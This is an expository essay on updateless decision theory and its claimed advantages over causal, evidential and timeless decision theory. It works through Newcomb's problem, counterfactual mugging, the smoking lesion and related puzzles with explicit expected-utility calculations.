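# Updateless Decision Theory: Its Claimed Gains over Causal and Evidential Decision Theory, and Whether a Semi-Formal Comparison Supports Them

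## Causal, evidential and timeless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent picks the overall plan that looks best by the beliefs it held before observing anything, then follows that plan whatever it observes. The theory took shape in 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality. Its supporters offered it as an improvement on causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), which philosophers had debated since the 1970s. They point to thought experiments in which an agent who follows either of the older theories predictably ends up poorer. In 2012 a LessWrong author writing as "orthonormal" tried to make such comparisons more rigorous by writing decision theories as computer programs that play games against one another. To judge what that exercise and later proofs support, readers need to know what the older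 theories recommend and why.

### Acts, outcomes and expected utility

Decision theorists describe a choice by listing the acts open to the agent, the states the world might be in, and the outcome of each act in each state. The *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), co-written by crazy88, uses the example of fire insurance. The owner of a $100,000 house can insure it for $100 or go without, and the house will burn or it won't, which makes four outcomes. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Utility need not be proportional to money. Someone with no savings might give $1 million a utility of 1,000 and $3 million a utility of 1,500.

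The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the person with no savings, an even chance of $3 million or nothing has an expected utility of 750, which is less than the utility of a sure million. For the house, suppose that the chance of a fire this year is 1 in 2,000, and that losing an uninsured home would be 4,000 times as bad for the owner as paying the premium. If paying the premium has a utility of −1, going without insurance has an expected utility of −2, so she should buy it, even though her expected loss in dollars is only $50.

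CDT and EDT agree that a rational agent maximises expected utility. They differ over which probabilities go into the sum.

### The two formulas

An agent's choice often affects how likely the outcomes are. For example, a student who studies is more likely to pass the exam. The probability of passing therefore has to depend on the act, and there are two ways to make it do so. Below, A is an act, O ranges over the possible outcomes, U is utility and Σ means the sum over all outcomes.

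| Evidential decision theory | Causal decision theory |
|---|---|
| Value of A = Σ P(O given that A is done) × U(O) | Value of A = Σ P(O if A were done) × U(O) |

The evidential formula uses ordinary conditional probability. The agent imagines learning that it has done A and revises all its other beliefs to fit, including beliefs about what led it to do A. Under the causal formula, the agent holds fixed everything the act doesn't influence, changes the act, and follows the effects forward. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with the supposition that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If we add this to what we already know, we conclude that something, perhaps sabotage, kept Hitler from using them. If we ask instead what would have happened had Germany built them, the likely answer is that he would have used them.

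Philosophers have made "if A were done" precise in several ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker proposed using the probability of the conditional statement in a 1972 letter, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978. A later version, based on Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, draws arrows from causes to effects, sets the act directly, and recalculates only what the act affects. The versions mostly give the same answers in the standard cases.

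The two formulas give the same answer for the student, because the only link between studying and passing is that studying helps the student pass. They can give different answers when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known case of this kind, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who gets 99% of these choices right has already predicted the agent's choice, and she put the million in the opaque box only if she expected one-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box.

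Treat dollars as utility. Given that the agent one-boxes, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99. Given that the agent two-boxes, it is full with probability 0.01. The evidential values are therefore:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An EDT agent one-boxes. (*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) works through the same version and mistakenly gives the first figure as $999,000, but has the correct $990,000 when the calculation appears again.) The agent would one-box even if the predictor were much less accurate, because with these prizes one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

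For the causal values, let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is already full. Neither act would change the contents, so the same p goes into both sums:

- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever p is, so a CDT agent takes both boxes. If the agent knows that it reasons this way, it should expect the predictor to know this too, so it should set p at about 0.01. It then values one-boxing at $10,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, so it expects to receive $11,000, compared with $990,000 for an EDT agent.

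Philosophers still disagree about whether one-boxing or two-boxing is rational. The case for one-boxing rests mostly on the arithmetic above. Two-boxers reply that a friend who could see into the opaque box and wanted the agent to do well would advise taking both boxes, whatever she saw. They also deny that one-boxers' greater wealth shows that one-boxing is rational. People who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich. On this view, the one-boxers had a full opaque box in front of them and would have received $1,000 more by taking both.

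According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some causal theorists hold that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes her forecast, even though one-boxing itself is irrational when the time comes. They concede that agents disposed to one-box do better, but deny that this makes one-boxing rational once the boxes are in front of you. Much of the argument about UDT repeats this disagreement, because UDT's supporters judge theories by how well their followers do, and many causal theorists reject that standard.

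### The smoking lesion

EDT looks fine if we judge it only by average winnings in Newcomb's problem. The standard case against it is the smoking lesion, which goes back to Brian Skyrms in 1980. In this scenario, contrary to fact, smoking doesn't cause cancer, and a single hidden condition causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. The question is whether someone who enjoys smoking should give it up.

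*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* includes a version with numbers. Smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility and cancer subtracts 10. The probability of cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she doesn't. The evidential value of smoking is then 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and the value of abstaining is 0.2 × (−10) = −2. An EDT agent therefore abstains, giving up a pleasure without making cancer less likely. A CDT agent uses the same probability of cancer, c, for both acts. Smoking is then worth 1 − 10c and abstaining is worth −10c, so she smokes.

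Defenders of EDT answer that a realistic agent knows her own inclinations. If the condition works by producing a craving, then an agent who notices the craving already has evidence that she has the condition, and smoking gives her no more. Given the craving, cancer is equally likely whether or not she smokes, so by the evidential formula she should smoke. Philosophers call this the "tickle defence", the tickle being the craving.

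Yudkowsky (2010) notes in *Timeless Decision Theory* that the defence's own proponents believe it also leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. If the agent can feel the same inclination that the predictor read, its final choice gives no further evidence about what is in the box. On that account, EDT can recommend smoking or one-boxing, but not both. Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that EDT goes wrong in other cases where the defence doesn't help. Still, the smoking lesion is weaker evidence against EDT than LessWrong writers sometimes suggest, because an EDT agent with decent self-knowledge may not get it wrong. For example, orthonormal's primer *Decision Theories* (2012), written as an introduction to the program comparison, dismisses EDT in two sentences, on the grounds that it gets this case wrong and is harder to formalise than its rivals.

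### Timeless decision theory

Gibbard and Harper thought that Newcomb's problem and cases like the smoking lesion have the same structure, so a consistent agent must either two-box and smoke or one-box and abstain. Yudkowsky replies that a CDT agent, if given the chance before the predictor makes her forecast, would bind himself to one-box, because the commitment would cause her to fill the box. The same agent would see no point in binding himself to abstain from smoking, because no commitment can remove a lesion. The two problems therefore differ even by causal standards.

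Timeless decision theory (TDT) is Yudkowsky's attempt to build that difference into the choice itself, without commitments. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) gives the rule: choose as though you controlled the output of the abstract computation you carry out, and so its output everywhere else it runs. The motivating example is a pair of calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both working out 123 × 456. Anyone who sees 56,088 on the first knows what the second will show, though neither display affects the other, because both depend on the same arithmetic. TDT represents this logical dependence as an extra node in the causal graph, from which both the agent's act and any accurate prediction of it follow. A TDT agent compares acts by changing that node. In Newcomb's problem the prediction changes along with the act, so one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing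 $11,000, and the agent one-boxes. In the smoking lesion problem the lesion doesn't depend on the node, so the agent smokes. Unlike UDT, though, TDT in its original form still has the agent update on what it has observed and then look for the best act in the situation it now believes it is in.

### What updating is, and how it can matter

A variation on the house owner example shows what dropping it means. Suppose a neighbourhood fund replaces the insurance company. The fund rebuilds any member's house that burns during the year, and in December it collects $100 from every member whose house did not burn. It cannot force anyone to pay, but the organisers know their neighbours well, and in January they admit only people who will pay.

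In January, before she observes how the year turns out, the owner's prior probability of a fire is 1 in 2,000. A policy specifies an action for everything she might observe. One policy is "pay if the house stands, let the fund rebuild if it burns". Another is "join if they'll have me, and refuse to pay if the house stands". Judged ex ante (from January), the paying policy has an expected utility equal to a loss of just under one premium. The refusing policy's expected utility is −2, because the organisers foresee her refusal and she spends the year uninsured.

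Now suppose that they have admitted her, and it is December and the house is standing. She updates by replacing her prior with probabilities conditional on what she has seen. The probability of a fire this year falls to zero, so by her updated beliefs paying the $100 would gain her nothing. If she cares only about the money and the house, and nobody will ever hold a refusal against her, keeping the $100 has the highest expected utility. She wants the same things she wanted in January but now prefers to depart from the plan she thought best then, which is called dynamic inconsistency.

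CDT and EDT both recommend refusing to pay. In the equations that Yudkowsky and Soares give for the two theories, the agent conditions on its observations before it compares acts, and the theories differ only in how they handle the act. A UDT agent instead uses its prior to compare whole policies, finds that paying is the best one, and hands over the $100 in December. It is debatable whether this is admirable consistency or a refusal to consider the facts.

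### How the theory came about

Ideas of this kind are older than LessWrong, which opened in February 2009. Yudkowsky and Soares name several philosophers with similar proposals, among them David Gauthier in 1994 and Gary Drescher in 2006. Further work followed quickly after the site opened, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* gives most of the dates. On 19 March 2009, Vladimir Nesov posted a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. In it, a predictor asks an agent for $100 after the agent loses a coin toss. If the agent had won, the predictor would have paid it $10,000, provided it expected the agent to hand over the $100 after a loss.

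Wei Dai published the first statement of UDT, which did not yet have that name, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August 2009. He asked what an AI with access to its own source code should output, and pointed out that his procedure does no explicit Bayesian updating. Six days later, Yudkowsky posted a summary of TDT, acknowledging that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of its open problems. In February 2010, Dai revised UDT so that the agent searches over policies instead of single acts. Yudkowsky's long paper on TDT came out the same year.

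orthonormal's primer appeared on 13 March 2012. The three parts of the comparison itself, under the title "A Semi-Formal Analysis", followed on 24 March, 6 April and 14 April.

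## How updateless decision theory chooses

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai presents his theory as a design for a computer program. He asks readers to imagine being this program, S, which is the decision algorithm of an AI. S receives an input X, a string of bits that encodes all its memories and current sensory data, and must return an output Y, its decision. The question is what program S should be, so running S cannot answer it.

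This version now goes by the name UDT1, and Dai's revision of February 2010 by the name UDT1.1.

### The original procedure

S contains a list of "world programs", P1, P2 and so on. Each describes a whole universe that might be the real one, and runs S as a subroutine wherever the agent makes a decision. S also has preferences about how these programs run. If its preferences about each program don't depend on what happens in the others, they can be represented by a weight for each program, which serves as a prior, and a utility for each way the program could run.

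When X arrives, S works through these steps:

1. Pick a possible output Y, and suppose that S returns Y on input X.
2. Trace what follows in every world program. Wherever a program calls S with X, it now gets Y. Code that differs from S but always gives the same answers gets Y too. Even code that returns only the first bit of S's answer, or agrees with S on some inputs, carries part of the effect.
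3. Where the consequences are too hard to work out exactly, assign probabilities to them.
4. Add up the utilities, using those probabilities and the original weights on the world programs.
5. Do the same for every other output, and return the one with the highest total.

S uses X to find the places where its answer makes a difference, but it does not use X to update the weights of the world programs.

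The neighbourhood fund from the previous section shows what this does. Suppose the organisers can forecast the owner's behaviour perfectly. She has two world programs, one for a year with a fire (weight 1/2,000) and one for a year without (weight 1,999/2,000). It is December, the house is standing, and the fund wants its $100. She receives this input only in the year without a fire. But the organisers made their forecast in January, before anyone knew which kind of year it would be, so the forecast appears in both programs, and in both it matches what S returns for this input. With the utilities used earlier (−1 for paying, −4,000 for losing the house uninsured), the totals are:

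- Pay: 1/2,000 × 0 + 1,999/2,000 × (−1) = −0.9995
- Refuse: 1/2,000 × (−4,000) + 1,999/2,000 × 0 = −2

So S pays, where a CDT or EDT agent would refuse. The UDT1 agent still includes the fire year in the sum after observing that her house didn't burn. She has no false beliefs about the house, and if it had burned, she would have received a different input and could have acted differently.

### Why it usually looks like updating

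Dai uses an urn of five red and five white balls to address the concern that an agent that never conditions on evidence cannot learn. Before each draw, S receives the record of draws so far as input and states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up, so confident mistakes lower the score sharply.

Suppose S is working out what number q to return when the record is a single red ball. Half of the possible orderings of the urn start with white. In those, S never receives this record, so q has no effect on the score. The other half start with red, and in four-ninths of these the next ball is red as well. The part of the expected score that depends on q is therefore:

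½ × [4/9 × log q + 5/9 × log(1 − q)]

This is highest at q = 4/9, the same answer ordinary updating gives. Someone who updates throws out the orderings that start with white and doubles the weight of the rest. That removes the ½ at the front, but a constant multiplier can't change which q is best.

The two methods choose differently only when the answer to X also matters in worlds where the agent doesn't receive X. It does in the fund problem, because the organisers forecast in both kinds of year what she would do if the house stood, but it doesn't in the urn problem. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, an entry in an online reference work, likewise states that the two methods disagree in only some of the problems that resemble Newcomb's and choose the same policy in normal ones.

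### Two copies with different numbers

Dai revised UDT1 because he found a counterexample. In it, someone copies an agent, labels the copies 1 and 2, and tells each its number. Each copy then chooses option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

A rule like "1 takes A, 2 takes B" solves this at once. UDT1 has trouble finding it because it evaluates one output for one input at a time. Copy 1 receives the input "1" and considers returning A. To put a value on that, it needs to know what S returns on the input "2", and there are two natural guesses:

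- Returning A on input 1 implies returning A on input 2. By symmetry, B implies B. The copies then match whatever they do, so both options look worthless.
- Returning A on input 1 implies returning B on input 2. By symmetry, B implies A. Both options now look worth $10, so copy 1 might as well return A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and returns A too, and they get nothing.

UDT1.1 puts X aside at first. It lists every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, works out what would happen in the world programs if S implemented each one, and selects the best. Only then does it look up what that mapping gives for X. Here there are four mappings:

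| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The tie between the last two mappings does not stop the copies from coordinating, because both run the same search in the same order and so select the same mapping. If they select the third, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

The flaw can show up even when one option is clearly better. Suppose an agent sees the result of a coin toss and then chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing unless it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. If a UDT1 agent treats the two choices as independent and is 90% sure that it would take $10 after the other result, then choosing $10 is worth 0.9 × $10 = $9 and choosing $20 is worth 0.1 × $20 = $2, so it takes the $10. It would reason the same way after the other result, which makes its pessimistic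 belief true. A UDT1.1 agent compares whole policies, finds that "take $20 either way" is best, and gets $20.

The repair works when every agent has the same source code and the same preferences, which limits its use in games between different programs. Dai took the numbered copies as a sign that if tracing logical connections isn't enough to coordinate an agent with its own copy, it probably won't be enough to get good and fair outcomes among agents who want different things.

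### McAllister's formula and Newcomb's problem

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), wrote out both versions with their motivation stripped away. The formula for UDT1.1 is:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over every E

The symbols mean the following:

- **f** is a policy, a function that assigns an output to each input the algorithm might receive.
- **E** is a list of execution histories ⟨E1, E2, …⟩, where E1 is one complete run of world program P1, E2 is one complete run of P2, and so on.
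- **U(E)** is the utility of all the world programs running in that way.
- **M(f, E)** is the probability that they would run in that way if the algorithm implemented f. For any given f, these probabilities add up to 1.
- **EU(f)** is the expected utility of the policy.

The algorithm finds the policy f* with the highest expected utility before it looks at any input. It then answers each input X with f*(X) and never needs to calculate an expected utility again. UDT1 instead uses M(X, Y, E), the probability of E if the algorithm were to return Y on input X, where this formula uses M(f, E), so UDT1 repeats the sum for each new input.

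In the simple case where the agent cares about each universe separately, the prior over worlds is part of U rather than a separate term. If P1 has weight 0.7 and P2 has weight 0.3, then U(E) is 0.7 times the utility of E1 plus 0.3 times the utility of E2. M represents a different uncertainty, about how a given program would run.

Newcomb's problem needs only one world program. It runs the predictor, fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, runs S, and pays out. The agent can receive only one input, so there are two policies. With the 99% predictor and dollars as utility, the terms are:

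| Execution history | U | M if S one-boxes | M if S two-boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box full, agent takes one | 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Box empty, agent takes one | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Box full, agent takes both | 1,001,000 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Box empty, agent takes both | 1,000 | 0 | 0.99 |

Multiplying each utility by its probability and adding the results gives an expected utility of 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing. The agent therefore one-boxes. An EDT or TDT agent gets the same figures.

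The recommendation depends on how the two columns for M are filled in. Someone who thinks like a causal decision theorist could give the box the same probability p of being full under either policy, and the same formula would then favour two-boxing by $1,000. UDT one-boxes because its supporters assume an M that reflects how the prediction depends on S's output, but the formula doesn't require that assumption.

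### The part that nobody built

Dai called the source of these probabilities a "mathematical intuition subroutine". He assumed that S had one but did not say how to build it. McAllister also leaves the workings of M out of the formalism, including how much of the world programs' code it can read. So UDT, as Dai and McAllister state it, is a rule for using answers it takes as given to questions of the form "what would happen if my program returned this?"

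This also weakens the numbered-copies example as a proof that UDT1 must fail. The formalism allows an M that leads copy 1 to expect the other copy to return B, and copy 2 to expect the other to return A. Copy 1 then returns A, copy 2 returns B, and both collect $10. But whoever wrote that M would have solved the problem in advance and built the solution into it. The same method could make a UDT1 agent choose almost anything. UDT1.1 requires much less of M in this case, since M only has to capture the fact that a program which implements a mapping returns what the mapping specifies.

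S's preferences must be stated as preferences about programs, and Dai named translating ordinary wishes about the physical world into that form as a second major open problem. He also suggested that the default setting should include every mathematical structure, not just a short list of universes, since we can't rule out the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that all such structures physically exist. He acknowledged that this would require solving both problems in their most general form.

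The search is also idealised. An agent with 20 possible inputs and two possible outputs already has more than a million policies to compare, and a real agent would have far more possible inputs, since X is supposed to contain everything the agent remembers. For simplicity, Dai described a brute-force search, but he expected a real agent to do something cleverer.

### Three ingredients

UDT1.1 combines logical dependence, no updating, and the choice of a whole policy. Other theories use only some of these features, so a case in which UDT does well may support only one of the features.

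Like TDT, UDT uses logical dependence, meaning that the agent takes into account everything that follows from the output of its decision procedure. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* treats this as the central principle of a family of "logical decision theories" and illustrates it with voting. A CDT agent considers what its single vote would change, which is usually nothing. An agent that uses logical dependence considers what would happen if everyone who reasons as it does voted or stayed at home, since they will probably all decide the same way. Of the ingredients listed, Newcomb's problem tests only this one, because the agent can receive only one input, so UDT's advantage over CDT there is no evidence for giving up updating.

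The fund example shows what difference not updating makes. A TDT agent recognises that the organisers' forecast depends on the output of her decision procedure. By December, though, she has conditioned on being a member and on the house standing. She therefore no longer considers the years with a fire, in which a favourable forecast could help her, and she keeps the $100.

The example of the numbered copies shows why choosing a policy is an additional step. A UDT1 agent has the other two ingredients but can still end up with nothing, because it chooses its answer to "1" without also choosing its answer to "2".

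| Theory | Logical dependence | No updating | Whole policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | No | No | No |
| EDT | Only where the act is evidence | No | No |
| TDT | Yes | No | No |
| UDT1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| UDT1.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Functional decision theory | Yes | Yes | In one version |
| Ambient decision theory | Yes, its main subject | Yes, as a variant of UDT | Not part of its definition |

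### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017, and it is the relative of UDT that academic philosophers are most likely to know. An FDT agent asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best results. Like a UDT agent, it doesn't update on its observations before choosing. The formula in their paper compares single acts, as UDT1 does, but FDT also has a version that compares policies and corresponds to UDT1.1.

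The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends two-boxing in his critical review *On Functional Decision Theory*, even in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. He holds this view even though almost all one-boxers in that version leave with $1 million and most two-boxers leave with $1,000.

FDT and UDT differ most in how they handle "if my program returned this". Yudkowsky and Soares change a node in a causal graph, as TDT does. They have no general method for drawing such a graph, so FDT has the same gap as UDT, though in a different place. Dai prefers something closer to EDT, in which the agent conditions on its program returning a certain output. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* points out that one can build UDT1.1 either way and argues that the choice has practical consequences.

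The argument uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both players run exactly the same program, either version of UDT cooperates, since the two outputs must match. But real agents would only approximate the ideal theory, probably in slightly different ways, so their programs would count as different computations. An agent that reasons causally sets its own output, treats the other's as fixed, and defects, because defecting gets it 1 more whatever the other player does. An agent that uses conditional probability can still treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. If the other player matches its choice with probability q, cooperating has an expected value of 2q and defecting has an expected value of q + 3(1 − q)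 = 3 − 2q, so it cooperates whenever q is above 0.75.

This is a fair objection to the causal version, but it depends on agents approximating the theory well enough to notice how similar they are, and the post concedes that they might not. The causal version also has at least one puzzle in its favor. It supposedly gives the right answer in Troll Bridge, a logical counterpart of the smoking lesion. Scott Garrabrant's way of classifying decision theories, which the post also reports, clarifies the disagreement. He asks whether a theory uses conditional probabilities or counterfactuals, whether it judges from the prior or from updated beliefs, and whether it identifies the agent with a physical object or with an algorithm. Updating is a separate question in his scheme, as in the table above. His other two questions share what the table calls logical dependence, and his scheme omits the choice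 between acts and policies.

### Ambient decision theory

Ambient decision theory focuses on logical dependence. In *Ambient Decision Theory*, Nesov defines it as a variant of UDT that replaces the mathematical intuition with first-order logic, the standard formal language for mathematical proofs. He treats how an agent controls things through logic as separate from UDT's updatelessness.

A controller ordinarily affects an outcome by setting a variable that the outcome depends on, as a thermostat affects the temperature of a room. A world program with no inputs has no such variable and computes one fixed result, just as 2 + 2 does. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) explains the sense in which a UDT agent can still control such a program. The agent's own code is part of the program, so different assumptions about what that code returns lead to different conclusions about the program's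 result.

In this approach, logical deduction replaces M. Vladimir Slepnev used the idea to describe a specific agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, also from 2010. The agent's world is a function that calls the agent and returns a utility, and the agent chooses by searching for proofs about what that function would return.

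## Counterfactual mugging and other cases where updating costs money

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes a case in which the agent's choice depends on whether it updates, and UDT's supporters have relied on this case ever since. Newcomb's problem can't show what an agent gains by refusing to update, because the agent observes nothing before it chooses.

### The coin toss

Omega is an imaginary predictor that never lies and can work out what people would do in situations that never arise. It comes to you and explains that it has just tossed a fair coin, that the coin landed tails, and that it would therefore like $100. If the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would hand over the $100 on tails. Nothing else depends on your answer. You will never meet Omega again, and you knew nothing about the game until the coin had landed.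 (Nesov was not quite the first to think of this. A commenter on his post points to a similar case by someone named Korff, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported in 2007.)

Only one situation calls for a decision, so there are two policies:

| Policy when asked | Heads | Tails | Value ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The $4,950 is ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100. If Omega is fallible but predicts payers and refusers correctly with the same probability q, paying still has the higher ex ante value whenever q is above 50.5%.

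Now condition on tails. The probability of heads drops to zero and takes the prize with it, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. CDT, EDT and TDT agents all refuse, by different routes:

- A CDT agent asks what paying would cause. The toss is in the past, and handing over $100 causes only the loss of $100.
- An EDT agent asks what paying would be evidence for. It would be excellent evidence that Omega would have paid out on heads, but the agent already knows that the coin didn't land heads.
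- A TDT agent recognises that Omega's prediction follows from the output of its own computation. If it pays, Omega would have paid on heads. But the agent has conditioned on tails, and on tails Omega pays nobody.

LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* gives the same answers for CDT and EDT but calls TDT's answer "undefined". Yudkowsky did regard the problem as open, but his original rule, applied as written, leads to refusing to pay.

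A UDT agent gives two world programs a weight of ½ each. It receives the request only in the tails program, but the heads program contains Omega's prediction of how it would answer, so the agent's output affects both. It values paying at $4,950, so it pays.

The UDT agent pays because it combines two of UDT's three ingredients, logical dependence and not updating. The TDT agent uses logical dependence but updates, so it refuses. An agent that kept the heads program in its sum but treated Omega's prediction as fixed would also refuse, because it would conclude that paying costs $50 on average and brings in nothing. The third ingredient, choosing a whole policy at once, makes no difference when only one input calls for a decision, so UDT1 does as well as UDT1.1.

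### The hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a woman is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a ride to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares count being left to die as a loss of $1,000,000.

Once in the city, CDT and EDT agents both see that paying would only make them $1,000 poorer, so they wouldn't pay. If they are clever enough to foresee this, they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them in the desert. Suppose that she misjudges payers and refusers equally often. The ex ante values are:

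- Pay on arrival: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Refuse on arrival: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem makes both boxes transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the first box when both are full. An agent who updates on seeing two full boxes knows that $1,001,000 is available and has no reason, causal or evidential, to leave any of it. CDT and EDT agents both lose again, because the predictor almost always foresees this and leaves the second box empty. If the predictor is 99% accurate and anyone who finds the second box empty takes the $1,000, a policy of one-boxing when both boxes are full has an expected payoff of $990,010, compared with $11,000 for two-boxing.

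These are the hitchhiker's figures with $1,001,000 added to each. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two problems are equivalent, yet many people would pay the driver in one and take both boxes in the other. They suspect the descriptions are responsible, since one draws attention to a pile of money and the other to dying in the desert. They also mention that refusing to pay the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. If people would pay out of gratitude, or because they gave their word, their intuition isn't evidence for a theory of how to get the most of what you want, so UDT's supporters should be careful about citing the hitchhiker.

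In both problems, the gain comes from giving up updating. The agent also has to consider some link between her choice and the prediction, but the link doesn't have to be logical. An EDT agent who judged policies by her prior beliefs would treat being a payer as evidence that the driver will rescue her, so she would pay.

### XOR blackmail

Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, discuss a case in which EDT loses and CDT doesn't. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

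- The house has no termites, and she will pay.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay.

In logic, "XOR" means "one or the other but not both." The agent receives the letter explaining the rule. An EDT agent reasons that if she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000, whereas if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000, so she pays. A CDT agent reasons that the termites are either there or not, whatever she does, so she keeps her $1,000.

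Before the letter arrives, the possibilities look like this:

| Policy on receiving the letter | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, −$1,000,000 | Letter, −$1,000 |
| Refuse | Letter, −$1,000,000 | No letter, $0 |

If the prior probability of termites is p, a policy of paying is worth −$1,000,000p − $1,000(1 − p), and a policy of refusing is worth −$1,000,000p. Refusing is better by $1,000(1 − p). At p = 0.1, for example, paying is worth −$100,900 and refusing −$100,000. *Cheating Death in Damascus* reaches the same verdict with a slightly different formula, which subtracts the $1,000 for a payer even when she has termites and no letter comes. The homeowner's policy controls only whether the letter comes when she has termites or when she doesn't.

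Levinstein and Soares think the case shows that EDT is fatally flawed, because EDT agents act on correlations that they can't exploit. But paying is correlated with the absence of termites only after the agent has conditioned on the letter. Beforehand, her policy is no evidence about termites, which are present with probability p whatever she would do. An EDT agent who compared policies by her prior would therefore do the calculation above and refuse to pay. So the loss can be attributed to either evidential reasoning or updating, and the example doesn't settle which. UDT does better than ordinary EDT here, but a CDT agent gets the same result as UDT without any of its ingredients.

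The comparison also depends on which agents are counted. EDT agents who receive the letter never have termites, so each loses only the $1,000 payment. CDT agents who receive it refuse to pay but always have termites, so each loses $1,000,000. Refusers do better only when the comparison includes agents who got no letter.

### Self-binding and paying not to know

Nesov notes that if you had heard about Omega's game in advance, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if you ever refused the request. After tails, refusing would then cost you more than the $100 Omega asks for, so even a CDT agent would pay. Before the toss, both CDT and EDT agents should be willing to spend almost $4,950 on such a contract. Both are dynamically inconsistent in the same way as the house owner who wanted to join the neighbourhood fund.

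Both agents would also bind themselves to one-box if they knew that the transparent boxes were coming. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it should be rational to behave predictably as though you had. Contracts take foresight and money, and an agent who simply acts as she would have bound herself to act saves both. They add that a CDT agent who could rewrite herself would stop using CDT for future problems of this kind but keep using it in those already under way. They don't think a theory that gives this advice can be the correct account of rational choice.

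Some causal theorists, including James Joyce, accept the inconsistency and say that it is rational. They reason that signing the contract causes the predictor to expect payment and paying later does not, so the two acts have different merits by causal standards. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that their argument from binding gets its force from another argument, that agents who behave this way end up with more utility. Schwarz similarly describes them as judging whether behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent. Anyone who rejects that standard can accept every figure in this section and still refuse to pay.

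Inconsistent agents can also have reason to avoid free information. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. An EDT agent knows that she will two-box once she sees the contents, whatever they are, and that the predictor has probably foreseen this. If she stays ignorant, she will one-box. If the predictor is 99% accurate, she expects $989,999 if she pays to stay ignorant and $11,000 if she doesn't, so she pays. A UDT agent adopts the policy of one-boxing whatever she sees, so she doesn't need to pay.

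A CDT agent wouldn't pay the dollar, because she would two-box either way. But she would avoid information in a modified version of Nesov's case, where Omega asks for her answer before showing her the coin and, on heads, pays out according to that answer. Agreeing to pay on tails is then an ordinary bet with an expected value of $4,950, so she agrees. If she saw the coin first, she would refuse to pay on tails, and Omega would foresee that and pay her nothing on heads. She should therefore be willing to give up almost $4,950 to keep the coin covered until she has answered.

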